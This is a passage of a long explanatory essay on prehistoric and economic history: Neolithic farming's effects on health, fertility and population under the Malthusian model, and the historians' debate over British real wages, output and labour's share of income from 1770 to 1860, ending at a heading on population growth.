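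Some evidence of infection doesn't depend on counting lesions, so it avoids the paradox. Archaeologists have found whipworm at Çatalhöyük, an early farming town in Turkey. Wells and Stock also cite genetic work that dates most changes in innate immune genes to the last 6,000 to 13,000 years, which suggests that disease was then killing people with some gene variants more often than others.

Researchers can also check what a lesion meant in a particular population, using methods reviewed in *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). The simplest is to separate active lesions from healed ones. In medieval London, people with active lesions on the surface of their bones tended to have died young, while people with healed ones had outlived their peers. Another method is survival analysis, which compares the ages at which people with and without a lesion died. Among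 Ancestral Puebloans in the American Southwest, people with enamel defects had a higher risk of death. In medieval Ireland, children with more marks of stress had lived longer, as one would expect from Wood's argument.

A third approach adds up many marks on each skeleton to give a single frailty score. When researchers first tried this in London, using 13 marks, a higher risk of death went with both the highest scores and the lowest, which belonged to the skeletons with the fewest marks. McFadden and colleagues would like to see more simulations, in which researchers invent a population, set its hidden risks and look at the cemetery that results. If very different risks produce the same cemetery, researchers can't tell from the bones which risks people faced.

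Most of these methods are hard to apply to the Neolithic because they need large numbers of well-preserved skeletons. McFadden and colleagues observe that most researchers mention the paradox and then interpret lesions in the old way. The case that early farmers had more infections is still fairly strong, since evidence from skeletons, parasites and genes supports it. No one can estimate from this evidence how much more often farmers were ill or how much worse they felt.

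### The share of young skeletons

Cemeteries are also the main source of evidence on births, because growth in births raises the share of young people among the dead. If half of all people die at ten and the other half at fifty, and the number of births never changes, half of each year's dead are ten-year-olds. If births instead grow by 1% a year, the ten-year-olds come from a generation 49% larger than that of the fifty-year-olds, so they make up 60% of the dead. The average age at death is then 26 instead of 30, although everyone's chances of survival are the same.

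A low average age at death may therefore only mean that a population was growing, although many of the 1984 studies treated it as a sign of bad health. But growth has to be fast to have much effect. At 0.1% a year, the average in this example falls by less than five months. The same bias makes a growing population's life expectancy look too low, so Neolithic farmers may have lived somewhat longer than the figures from their cemeteries suggest.

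Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel used the share of young skeletons to measure births. His index divides the number of skeletons aged 5 to 19 by the number aged 5 or over, excluding younger children because so few of their bones survive. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) reports the index for 101 cemeteries. The median was 0.164 before farming and 0.268 afterwards, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (P = 0.006). The index showed no sign of population growth among the foragers, rose for about 720 years after farming reached an area, then levelled off for nearly a thousand years. A sample of 62 North American cemeteries showed the same signal over 600 to 800 years (Naji, 2005).

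Turning the index into a number of births is harder. Bocquet-Appel estimated in *When the world's population took off* (2011) that farming added about two births per woman. Wells and Stock cite an estimate from his work that births per woman in the Near East rose from 4.5 to 10. An average of 10 is about as high as demographers have observed anywhere.

Galeta and Pankowská (2023), in *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios*, found two problems with Bocquet-Appel's formula. He derived it from populations that mostly lived longer than Neolithic people probably did. He also derived it from large numbers of deaths, but 72% of his cemeteries held fewer than 100 skeletons. In a sample of 100 from a population where 10% of deaths occur between ages 5 and 19, the observed share can range from 4% to 19% by chance. Their corrected method gave annual growth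 rates that were on average 0.61 percentage points lower, but slightly higher birth rates. They also note a recent argument that the index responds more to changes in death rates than in births.

This correction matters because small differences in growth rates compound. In Bocquet-Appel's theory, as *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes it, early farming populations grew by 1–2% a year. At 1% a year, a population of 100 would have grown to about 129,000 in 720 years. At 0.4%, it would have grown to about 1,800. Rapid growth must therefore have been brief or confined to families settling new land.

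Radiocarbon dates provide a check on population growth that doesn't depend on skeletons, assuming that more people leave more remains to date. The 8,023 dates that Downey and colleagues gathered from 24 regions of Europe also show steep growth once farming arrived, followed within centuries by a widespread collapse. Studies of DNA inherited through the mother also place population expansions at about the time people took up farming in Europe, south-east Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. So populations did grow, though nobody knows how many more children the average woman had.

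### More births and more child deaths

Evidence from the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the northern Philippines, suggests how farmers could be both sicker and more numerous. Some Agta live in settled camps and do more farm work than others. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, tested the blood of 345 Agta. People in more settled camps had more viral infections and parasitic worms, and more of their children died. But mothers in these camps gave birth to enough additional children that they still had more surviving children.

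According to *Demography of grandmothering*, settled mothers had 7.7 births on average and mobile mothers 6.6. The child survival rate would have to be a seventh lower in the settled camps to cancel that difference.

Several changes could have shortened the time between births in the Neolithic. A mother who has to carry her youngest child from camp to camp has good reason to wait before having another, but a mother living in a village has less need to. Porridge allows earlier weaning, and since breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, the next pregnancy comes sooner. But earlier weaning also deprives a baby of breast milk's protection against infection, and villages have dirtier water and more animals living close to people. Wells and Stock argue that pregnancies and infections both diverted energy from growth, so children could have grown up shorter even as food became more plentiful.

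Suppose forager women have an average of 4.5 children, of whom 2 (44%) reach adulthood, so the population is stable. Their descendants take up farming and have two more births each, as Bocquet-Appel estimated, but only 35% of the children reach adulthood.

| | Foragers | Farmers at first | Farmers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births per woman | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Children who reach adulthood | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
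| Children who die | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

With 2.3 surviving children per woman, population doubles roughly every 135 years, even though the typical mother loses nearly two more children than her ancestors did. In the second stage of Bocquet-Appel's theory, deaths eventually catch up with births and growth stops, as it had before farming, but with more births and more deaths. Child deaths on this scale are plausible. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, Karnofsky averages figures for modern foragers and finds that about 35% die before age 15. Some estimates he consulted for earlier populations exceed half.

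The Agta are only one people. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024) compared 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies and found a less consistent pattern. Hunter-gatherers had about 4.6 children, people who farmed by simple methods 5.6 and intensive farmers 4.1, but the groups overlapped so much that these categories were almost useless for predicting fertility. Within societies, women who farmed more did have more children, with 0.33 more births for each increase of one standard deviation in farming's share of their work. Wage work and schooling lower fertility in many of these societies, which may hide some of the effect that farming had before either existed. Still, the evidence from living peoples supports the claim that farming raised fertility better than the claim that it added as many as two births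 per woman.

### The Malthusian model

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until food becomes scarce enough to stop it. Economists often write the model like this:

y = A(T/L)^b

Here y is output per head, T is the amount of land and L is the population. A is the level of technology, and b, a number between 0 and 1, measures how quickly crowding reduces output per head. When y is high, people have more children and fewer of them die, so L rises. But more people on the same land means that y falls. Population stops growing only when y is back at the level where births equal deaths. With y fixed at that level in the long run, rearranging the equation gives the population:

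L = T(A/y)^(1/b)

So L grows in proportion to A^(1/b). If b is 0.5 and farming raises A by 50%, population is multiplied by 1.5², or 2.25, in the long run. The table shows the change, with everything equal to 1 at the start.

| | Population | Output per head | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Just after farming begins | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Population has grown by half | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.84 |
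| Population has doubled | 2.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 |
| Long run | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 |

Total output more than doubles, but in the long run people are no richer than before. Those who live through the change gain, and so do their children, but the gain shrinks over time. Population would take about 160 years to reach its new level if it grew steadily at 0.5% a year, and about 800 years at 0.1%.

Farming altered births and deaths directly, so the long-run level of y may differ from its level before farming. If mothers can have children closer together on the same amount of food, population keeps growing at incomes that would once have held it steady, and y ends up lower. If y settled 10% below its old level, the population in the example would rise to 2.8 times its original size instead of 2.25. More disease raises y, as the gains in height after epidemics suggest, which is one reason food per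 head is a poor guide to welfare in such a world.

### Tests and objections

The best-known test is *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), by the economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor. They compared countries at dates between the years 1 and 1500. They isolated the effect of technology by using how early each region took up farming, because regions that started early kept a technological lead for millennia. Places with better technology or more productive land had much denser populations but no detectably higher income per head, as the model predicts. Baten's height data also fit the model, since they showed no clear link to technology.

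The income finding is much less secure than the population finding. Only about thirty countries have income estimates for 1500, and these are partly guesswork. Where historians assumed that people lived near subsistence because there was no evidence of anything better, a test using their estimates will reproduce that assumption. The data also begin thousands of years after the first farmers, so they can't show what happened to the people who took up farming.

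In the simple model, population rises towards a ceiling and stays there, which fits poorly with the collapse that Downey and colleagues found. Exhausted soil or a new disease could bring population down again, but then A or the death rate must have changed for reasons outside the equation. The economist Ester Boserup raised the deeper objection that crowding may lead people to invent better methods, so that A depends on L. The model also treats all output as food. Better pottery or cloth makes life more pleasant without necessarily feeding more children, so these improvements could last.

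None of these objections shows that early farmers had a large, permanent rise in food per head. Neolithic technology improved so slowly that population growth of 0.5% a year would have been enough to absorb most of the gains.

### Reasons to take up farming

The first farmers had reason to farm even if their descendants were no better off, because they weren't choosing on behalf of people living five hundred years later. In the model, output per head is 50% higher for those who switch first, and a couple who use the extra food to raise another child bear only a tiny part of the crowding this causes.

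Returning to foraging also becomes difficult. Once population has reached 2.25 times its old level, going back would cut output per head by a third, because the land cannot support that many foragers. A group could therefore become dependent on farming within a few generations without ever preferring it.

The early gain may not have existed everywhere, however. Farming produces far more food per hectare than foraging, but perhaps no more per hour of work. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, recorded what Agta adults in ten camps were doing at intervals through the day. On average, adults spent about 35% of daylight at leisure. The estimates imply that adults in a camp where 80% of the work away from camp was farming or other non-foraging work had about 15 percentage points less leisure than adults in a camp that only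 foraged, or nearly two hours less in a twelve-hour day. Most of the difference was among women, who had about 22 points less leisure. The estimate for men was too uncertain to show any difference.

Ten camps is a small sample, and the Agta mostly work in other people's rice fields, which yield much more than Neolithic plots did. But the finding about women has a parallel in skeletons from early farming communities in central Europe. Women there put more strain on their arms than today's athletes do, probably because they spent so much time grinding grain.

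Foragers may have accepted more work because they had already run short of land. When game and wild plants grow scarce, food per hectare starts to matter more than food per hour. The flat share of young skeletons before farming is evidence against this explanation in Europe, but weaker evidence against it in the Near East, where people first domesticated crops without neighbouring farmers to copy. Alternatively, the change may have been too gradual for anyone to notice they were making a choice. *Human-Plant Coevolution* models a process in which people's use of wild plants slowly makes the plants more useful. The plants then support more people, who need more of them.

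Migrants brought farming to much of Europe, so its spread there required few foragers to take it up. A group that grows by 0.3% a year will be about twenty times its original size after a thousand years. Farming could spread across a continent because farmers had more surviving children, whether or not they lived better than their neighbours.

### Stored grain and inequality

Farmers have to store their harvest, which a chief can guard, tax or steal. In the model, if a small elite takes 20% of all output and population adjusts until ordinary farmers are back at their old income of 1, each farmer must produce 1.25 to keep 1. With the earlier example's numbers, population then settles at 1.44 times its original level instead of 2.25, and output per head is 25% higher than before farming. The elite receives all of that increase, so average income grows while the typical person gains nothing.

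The tax reduces the number of ordinary farmers but doesn't make them poorer in the long run. However, their number falls because some of their children die or are never born, and a new tax hurts the people who first have to pay it.

Not all forager societies were equal. Karnofsky, who thinks life was probably somewhat better before farming than just after it, quotes an anthropologist's survey in which most of the unequal forager societies lived at high densities and stored food on a large scale. Storage and crowding may therefore contribute more to inequality than cultivation itself, and both could take a long time to develop after people began to farm. Ubelaker reports health differences between social classes in skeletons from the Bronze Age in the eastern Mediterranean, which began more than three thousand years after farming did there.

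## British wages and output from 1770 to 1860

Historians still disagree about how much British workers gained before 1840, even though many records survive of their wages and the prices they paid for bread, coal and cloth. Pessimists hold that wages barely rose while output grew, while optimists think workers gained at least as much as anyone else.

Charles Feinstein produced the standard figures for the pessimist view of living standards. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), he concluded that the average working-class family's living standard improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared Feinstein's wage figures with output growth and found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12%.

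Other historians find much larger gains over the same sixty years. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports a rise in real wages of 46.5% based on the work of Gregory Clark, the leading optimist, and 35% based on that of Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Crafts also points out that Allen's own analysis used 18% rather than the 12%, because Allen combined Feinstein's money earnings with his own cost-of-living index.

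| Measure | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, as Allen gave it | 46% |

Clark, Humphries and Weisdorf studied England, while the others studied Great Britain, but most of the disagreement comes from how they measured prices and working time.

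### Prices and weights

The price index used to calculate a real wage tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Each item is weighted by its share of a family's spending, and the choice of weights can change the estimated real wage a great deal. Suppose money wages rise by 40% while food becomes 30% more expensive and clothing 30% cheaper. If families spend 70% on food and the rest on clothing, the cost of living rises by 12% and the real wage by 25%. If they spend 85% on food, the cost of living rises by 21% and the real wage by only 16%.

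Allen attributes Clark's optimism to a new price index. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), he compared the sources and weights behind Clark's index and Feinstein's. He thought some of Clark's changes were improvements but many made the index worse. He then built an index from what he considered the best parts of both, and it was much closer to Feinstein's. Even with Clark's index, Allen finds a pause in wage growth, but a smaller shift of income away from workers.

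Wage estimates also depend on which workers they include. According to *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010*, Clark's national series averages men's wages across sectors, weighted by the share of men employed in each. This average rises when men move to better-paid sectors, even if no job pays more than before. Clark found that town wages were up to 25% higher than farm wages, but that rent and other costs cancelled most of the advantage. A labourer who moved to Manchester could therefore raise the national average wage without being much better off.

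The series assumes throughout that women's total earnings were 25% of men's. This was roughly true in 1851 and 1861, when about half as many women as men reported an occupation and women's average wage was about half of men's. If women earned more relative to men in 1780, before machines replaced hand spinning, the series overstates how fast the average worker's pay grew.

The low estimates are not independent, since Feinstein's 12% and Allen's 18% use the same money earnings. Crafts nevertheless sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf. The price evidence better supports a rise of less than 20%, but that case depends heavily on Allen's judgement of which price series are best.

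### Days worked and annual contracts

Many old wage records give pay by the day, and historians have usually multiplied it by 250 days to estimate yearly income. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, argue that this overstates incomes in the Middle Ages, when people worked fewer days, and understates them during the Industrial Revolution, when they worked more. To avoid guessing the number of days worked, they collected 6,800 payments made between 1260 and 1850 to unskilled Englishmen hired by the year, such as herdsmen, footmen and watchmen.

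These men often received board and lodging as well as cash. Humphries and Weisdorf valued their keep with a basket that Allen had designed, which contains 2,500 calories of food and drink a day plus linen, light, fuel and rent. They then divided total pay by the cost of the same basket:

real income = (cash + cost of basket) ÷ cost of basket

Board and lodging therefore always count as exactly one basket, so any growth in real income has to come from the cash. By about 1850 cash made up some 70% of pay, so a man earned about 3.3 baskets a year. This method would miss any change in the quality of the meals employers served.

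Dividing annual pay by the daily wage also gives an estimate of how many days a year day labourers worked. If men could choose between daily and annual work, both should have paid about the same over a year. So if an annual worker earned £20, or 4,800 pence, and a day labourer earned 16 pence a day, the labourer must have worked about 300 days. By this method, the working year grew from fewer than 150 days in medieval times to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Hans-Joachim Voth, who used court testimony to study how people spent their time, put it as high as 330.

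If the working year grew by a fifth between 1780 and 1840, the 35% rise in yearly wages would be a rise of only 12.5% in pay per day. Humphries and Weisdorf agree that workers probably achieved their gains by working more days a year.

Their sample is also unusual. They estimate that only about 16% of hired men were on annual contracts by the 1850s. Only 14% of the payments come from the north of England, where much of the new industry was, although they reweighted the regions by population. They tested whether annual workers were typical by assuming that day labourers earned 5% more a year from about 1700 onwards, and found a similar trend. But a fixed premium could hardly have changed the trend, so a real test would need evidence of whether the premium grew or shrank.

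Longer working years also complicate the comparison between pay and output. If the working year grows from 250 days to 300 while daily pay and daily output stay the same, yearly pay and output per worker both rise by 20%. But a historian who multiplies the day wage by 250 in both periods will find no rise in pay and conclude that employers took the whole gain. Feinstein's index is less exposed to this error because it measures earnings rather than wage rates. Allen, who relied on it, did not adjust for longer years either, and says some of the productivity growth he reports may come from people working more.

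### A smaller gap with newer data

Crafts argued in 2020 that Allen had overstated the gap between wages and output, mainly because output per worker had grown by less than the 46% Allen used. Allen took that figure from estimates that Crafts had published with Knick Harley, joined to Feinstein's for the years after 1830. Crafts recalculated it from the same sources and got 39%. The annual British GDP figures that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues had since produced give 38.4%.

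Crafts kept Allen's real wage series and changed only the output data, so his results don't depend on a more optimistic view of pay. In the table, every series equals 100 in 1770.

| Year | Real consumption wage | Real product wage | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1780 | 105.2 | 97.0 | 104.0 |
| 1790 | 109.3 | 97.6 | 104.2 |
| 1800 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 113.8 |
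| 1810 | 109.6 | 109.8 | 118.7 |
| 1820 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 115.9 |
| 1830 | 114.3 | 124.3 | 124.7 |
| 1840 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 143.9 |
| 1850 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 154.3 |
| 1860 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 164.1 |

From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 43.9% and the real consumption wage by 27.1%. Output per worker therefore grew 1.6 times as much as wages, compared with 3.8 times using the figures of 46% for output and 12% for wages. By 1850 the gap between output and wage growth had almost closed. By Allen's figures, real wages rose by 123% between 1840 and 1900, while output per worker rose by 90%.

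Estimates of growth in output per worker have been revised most for the years from 1800 to 1830. In the 1960s Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that it grew by 1.3% a year, which would have raised it by 47% over the three decades. Allen's figure was 0.63% a year, and Crafts's is 0.31%, or about 10% over the whole period. A large part of the gains that seemed to be missing from wages, and that historians had tried to trace to the incomes of the rich, probably never existed.

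Clark thinks growth was slower still. He estimates that output per person rose 29% from 1760 to 1860, whereas Crafts had earlier estimated 73%. Both figures are well below the doubling in Nardinelli's account. Clark accepts the usual figure for mid-nineteenth-century national income but believes that people hid more property income from the tax collector in 1801 than Deane and Cole allowed for. If so, Britain was richer in 1801 than they estimated and grew less afterwards.

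Allen gives good reasons to doubt this. Clark's evidence comes from rents on newly let charity property, and when prices are rising, as they were around 1801, new tenants pay more than existing ones. Estimates of national income by three writers of the time also range from £204 million to £243 million, after Allen's adjustment of one English figure to include Scotland. Deane and Cole's estimate of £232 million falls within that range.

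### Why cheap cloth did not buy much bread

The real product wage rose by 39.8% between 1770 and 1840, much more than the consumption wage. Crafts used the same money earnings for both, so the whole difference comes from the prices used to adjust them.

A hypothetical mill shows how this can happen. Its workers always receive 60% of what the cloth sells for, and they spend their pay on bread at a shilling a loaf. A better machine then lets each worker make 50% more cloth, and competition lowers the price of cloth.

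| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth made per worker each week (yards) | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Price of a yard (shillings) | 2 | 1.5 | −25% |
| Weekly pay (shillings) | 12 | 13.5 | +12.5% |
| Pay measured in cloth (yards) | 6 | 9 | +50% |
| Pay measured in bread (loaves) | 12 | 13.5 | +12.5% |

The workers' product wage, which is their pay measured in cloth, keeps up with output, but their consumption wage, measured in bread, lags far behind even though their share of the mill's income has not changed. The owner's income also buys only 12.5% more bread, and most of the benefit goes to the cloth's buyers.

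Many buyers of British goods were abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell by about 44% relative to the price of imports. Cotton goods made up a large share of British output but a much smaller share of what a labourer's family bought. Cheaper exports therefore lowered the price of British output more than they lowered the cost of living.

The two wages and the labour share fit together in one identity:

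real consumption wage = output per worker × labour share × (price of output ÷ cost of living)

In Crafts's figures, the cost of living rose by 10% relative to the price of output between 1770 and 1840, and labour's share fell from 61.0% to 59.2%. The change in prices accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between output per worker and purchasing power, and the fall in labour's share accounts for the rest.

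### The labour share from 1800 to 1840

One can estimate how labour's share changed by taking the share in a year when it is roughly known and multiplying it by the growth of the product wage relative to output per worker. Crafts starts with 55.8% in 1800, an average from Allen's data for the 1790s. The product wage then rose from 104.2 to 139.8, a factor of 1.342, while output per worker rose from 113.8 to 143.9, a factor of 1.265.

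labour share in 1840 = 55.8% × 1.342 ÷ 1.265 = 59.2%

Using the consumption wage here is a mistake, because it brings in the price of things like imported sugar that are not part of British output. The consumption wage grew by a factor of only 1.163 over the same years, which would give a different answer:

55.8% × 1.163 ÷ 1.265 = 51.3%

Allen's estimate for 1840 was 49.0%. He had to use the consumption wage because the annual GDP price index that Crafts used did not yet exist. The choice of wage accounts for 7.9 points of the 10.2-percentage-point difference between Allen's result and Crafts's, and other data account for the rest.

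Allen had anticipated the objection. He also calculated labour's share in current money, dividing total pay by total income, so that he needed no price index. The share still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. He used Deane and Cole's national income figures for this calculation but replaced their wages with Feinstein's. The dispute is therefore partly about how large Britain's money income was.

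Most other estimates support Crafts, including Allen's own later estimates from 2019. These use social tables, in which writers of the time listed the number of families in each class and what they earned.

| Estimate of labour's share | About 1800 | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, 2009 | 55.8% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Allen's social tables, 2019 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% |
| Clark | 57.7% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
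| Crafts | 55.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |

Humphries and Weisdorf find that labour's share of national income fell from a peak of over 80% in the late sixteenth century to below 60% during early industrialisation, then recovered to 65% towards the end of the Industrial Revolution. They see this as support for a milder version of Engels' pause. In the appendix to his 2009 paper, Allen himself cites a breakdown of national income for 1856 in which wages, salaries and the labour income of the self-employed make up 57.8%, ten points more than his own estimate for 1850.

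Crafts's estimates are good evidence against a large fall in labour's share, but they are too rough to establish a rise. They go from 59.2% in 1840 to 65.3% in 1850 and back to 60.2% in 1860, and swings that large are more likely to reflect errors in the data than real changes in labour's share. The trend also depends on the starting date, because labour's share fell by 5.2 points in the thirty years before 1800 and rose by 3.4 points afterwards. Crafts suggests that if Engels' pause was a period in which workers lost part of their share, it belongs in the late eighteenth century, before steam power mattered much.

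Profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, while the share going to landowners as rent fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. Owners of land and capital together received 39% at the start and 40% at the end, so the increase in the profit share came almost entirely from the landowners' share.

### How little growth there was to share

Crafts attributes low wages mostly to slow productivity growth. Despite the period's famous inventions, output per worker in 1820 was only 16% above its 1770 level. Even if the gains had been divided equally, pay would have risen by only 16%.

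He also estimated total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth not explained by more labour, capital or land. One way to calculate it is to subtract the growth of those inputs from the growth of output. This gives 0.32% a year for 1770–1800, 0.38% for 1800–1830 and 0.64% for 1830–1860. Another is to add up the growth in what each input earned, weighted by its share of income. For 1800–1830, wages grew by 0.59% a year, the profit rate fell by 0.21% and rents per acre grew by 1.60%:

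0.6 × 0.59 − 0.25 × 0.21 + 0.15 × 1.60 = 0.54% a year

The two answers should match, so the gap between 0.38% and 0.54% fairly indicates how imprecise the data are. If all of the 0.54% improvement in the second calculation had gone to wages, product wages would have grown by 0.54 ÷ 0.6, or 0.9%, a year. Over the thirty years, they would have risen by about 31% instead of 19%.

Productivity grew slowly because the new machines affected only a small part of the economy. Textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851. Early steam engines burned so much coal that few businesses found them worth using, and steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt patented his engine.

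The most recent major estimate of productivity agrees with this picture. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, find that English productivity grew by 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. The later rate is about 0.5% a year, close to the average of Crafts's first set of figures for 1800–1860. The agreement is useful because the paper does not rely on GDP estimates.

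They relied instead on the Malthusian link between population and wages, which they could measure because the Black Death killed a large part of the population and wages rose. When wages in later centuries were higher than population size would predict, they attributed the difference to higher productivity.

The simplest model in the working paper estimates that productivity grew by 19% per decade after 1810. The estimate falls to 5% when the model accounts for capital investment and for coal, which made production less dependent on land.

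Bouscasse and colleagues used Clark's wages for unskilled builders, which fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity grew. They attribute this to rapid population growth rather than a shift of income to capitalists. They also checked Allen's wage series and judged that the differences were too small to affect their conclusions. But their study covers six centuries, in which wages sometimes doubled or halved. Differences that are small on that scale can still change whether a labourer in 1840 appears 18% or 46% better off than his grandfather.

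### What a stable share leaves out

Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for a technology that raises productivity quickly while cutting labour's share of income for a long time, which is what many people fear from AI. He repeats this in the version published in 2022. He is probably right about labour's share. British productivity did not grow rapidly before 1830, and the large fall in the share appears mainly in estimates that used the wrong price index or older income data. However, this only removes a supposed example of the danger, because Britain's economy grew too slowly to show how workers would fare under fast growth.

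His figures also show a much worse record for living standards than for labour's share of national income. Between 1790 and 1830, that share rose from 57.1% to 60.7% and output per worker grew by 20%, but the real consumption wage rose by less than 5%. Someone who started work at 20 in 1790 would have been 60 in 1830, when a year's pay bought almost no more than it had at the start. The real consumption wage rose by 30% over the next two decades, too late to help most of that generation.

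The average also hides differences between workers. Crafts calculated labour's share from the earnings of manual workers, so his method assumes that the pay of clerks, shopkeepers and other non-manual workers rose at the same rate. The lower middle class grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, and people who moved up into it may have gained much more than the wage index shows. Crafts acknowledges that handloom weavers lost most of their income when power looms spread, but their losses barely affect a national average because workers in other trades were earning more.

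## Explanations for slow wage growth in Britain

In the wage series that Allen and Crafts both use, a year's pay bought only 14% more in 1830 than in 1770, but 35% more in 1860 than in 1830. Historians have offered four main explanations for the slow start. Capital may have been too scarce to equip the workforce, population may have outgrown the land, war and tariffs may have made food expensive, or productivity may have grown too slowly to support faster wage growth. Several could be true at once, but they differ on who gained from growth and what ended the slow period.

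### Scarce capital

Economists used to explain flat wages during industrialisation by surplus labour. W. Arthur Lewis argued in 1954 that factories in poor countries could keep hiring workers from overcrowded farms without raising pay. Allen doubts that this happened in Britain, where only 36% of workers were in farming in 1801, compared with 75–80% in the countries Lewis had in mind. He proposed instead that Britain was short of capital, and built a model to show how this shortage could first hold wages back and then disappear.

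In the model, labour (L), capital (K) and land (T) produce a single kind of output (Y):

Y = f(AL, K, T)

A is the amount of work each person can do, so a rise in A has the same effect on production as extra workers. Economists call such a rise labour-augmenting technical change. If A doubles, ten people can do the work of twenty, but only if they have enough machines and workshops for twenty.

The effect on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. Allen estimates it at about 0.2 for 1810. At that value, when capital becomes 10% more expensive relative to labour, employers cut capital per worker by only about 2%. He gives two reasons for the low figure. Much investment went into houses and streets for the growing towns, and each new job required roughly the same amount of both. Most trades also had only one practical way of working.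 In the 1760s, English weavers used much the same looms as Indian weavers, although English wages were far higher.

Suppose a hundred weavers work a hundred looms, and a new method lets each weaver tend 1.2 looms. Now 83 weavers can run every loom, and the other 17 will accept lower pay to get work. Wages fall, and the loom owners take the gain. Once the owners build another twenty looms, they need all hundred weavers again, and wages can rise.

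In the simplest version of such a model, with σ as the elasticity, income divides between capital and labour like this:

capital's income ÷ labour's income = constant × (K ÷ AL)^(1 − 1/σ)

With σ at 0.2, the exponent is −4. If capital falls by 5% relative to effective labour (AL), capital's income rises by 23% relative to labour's. If labour started with 60% of income and capital with 25%, and land kept its 15%, labour's share would drop to about 56%. With σ at 1, the exponent is zero, so the shares stay the same however scarce capital becomes.

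The shortage ends because the owners save. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumed that landlords and capitalists did all the saving. He estimated how much of their income they saved from the historical record:

investment ÷ output = 0.138 × land's share + 0.196 × capital's share

With Allen's income shares, this gives investment of 7.6% of output in 1800 and 9.7% in 1850. So technical change makes capital scarce, which raises profits, and those profits pay for more capital. When capital grows as fast as effective labour, wages rise in line with productivity.

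### Testing the model

Allen had too few data to estimate the production function statistically, so he calibrated it, which means choosing parameters that reproduce known facts. He set labour's share of income at 68% in 1770 and 58% in 1860, capital's at 10% and 32%, and land's at 22% and 10%. These labour shares are well above those in his own historical series, but they fall by a similar amount. He then chose the growth of A so that the model's GDP matched actual GDP. This required A to grow by 0.4% a year until 1801, 1.3% a year from 1801 to 1830, and 1.4% a year for most of the rest of the century.

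Given the actual workforce and land area, the model reproduces the slow growth of wages and the date when they began to catch up. It also reproduces a doubling of the profit rate between 1800 and 1840 and a slow rise in rents. It does fairly well even after 1860, although data from that period were not used to calibrate it.

This is only partly the independent confirmation that Allen considers it to be. He used no information about the distribution of income between 1770 and 1860, but if labour's share falls from 68% to 58%, wages must end up 15% behind output per worker, whatever happens in between. The real test is therefore whether the model gets the timing of that gap right.

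He also ran the model without some of the historical changes. When productivity grew at its pre-industrial rate, the model produced no growth and no rise in inequality. Without population growth, the lag in wages almost disappeared, because owners no longer had to equip so many new workers. The model worked almost as well with Clark's more optimistic wage estimates.

### The model with Crafts's labour shares

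The strongest objection to the model is that labour's share of income may never have fallen by much. Crafts puts it at 60.2% in 1860, close to Allen's 58%, but at only 61.0% in 1770. On Crafts's figures, capital's share grew as landowners' share fell, and the shares are no evidence that labour was hard to replace with capital and land combined. The model's low elasticity of substitution would then lose its main evidence, although it could still be correct.

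Profit rates also fit Allen's model badly. The model has the rate doubling, but Crafts estimates it at 15.3% in 1800, 14.1% in 1830 and 15.9% in 1840. Business records that Allen cites show returns of 9–13% in cotton around 1800 and 12–16% in woollen firms in the 1850s. Allen argues that the woollen figure understates the return on buildings and machines, because about half of those firms' capital was credit to customers.

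Crafts's estimates also cast doubt on Allen's account of saving. If capitalists and landlords saved the fractions of their income that Allen estimated but received the shares that Crafts found, investment would have fallen from 7.6% of output in 1800 to 6.2% in 1850. It actually rose to about 10%. One could estimate new savings rates to match this rise, but a growing profit share would then no longer explain how it was funded.

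The model also has only one good, so it leaves out the difference between cloth and bread prices. That difference explains most of the gap between output and purchasing power in Crafts's data.

A weaker version of the argument is still plausible, in which scarce capital held back wages and output together without moving income from workers to owners. According to Crafts's growth figures, capital per worker rose by about 0.4% a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 1.6% a year over the next thirty years. Extra capital raises output per worker, and normally wages too, whether or not the elasticity is low.

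### Population growth

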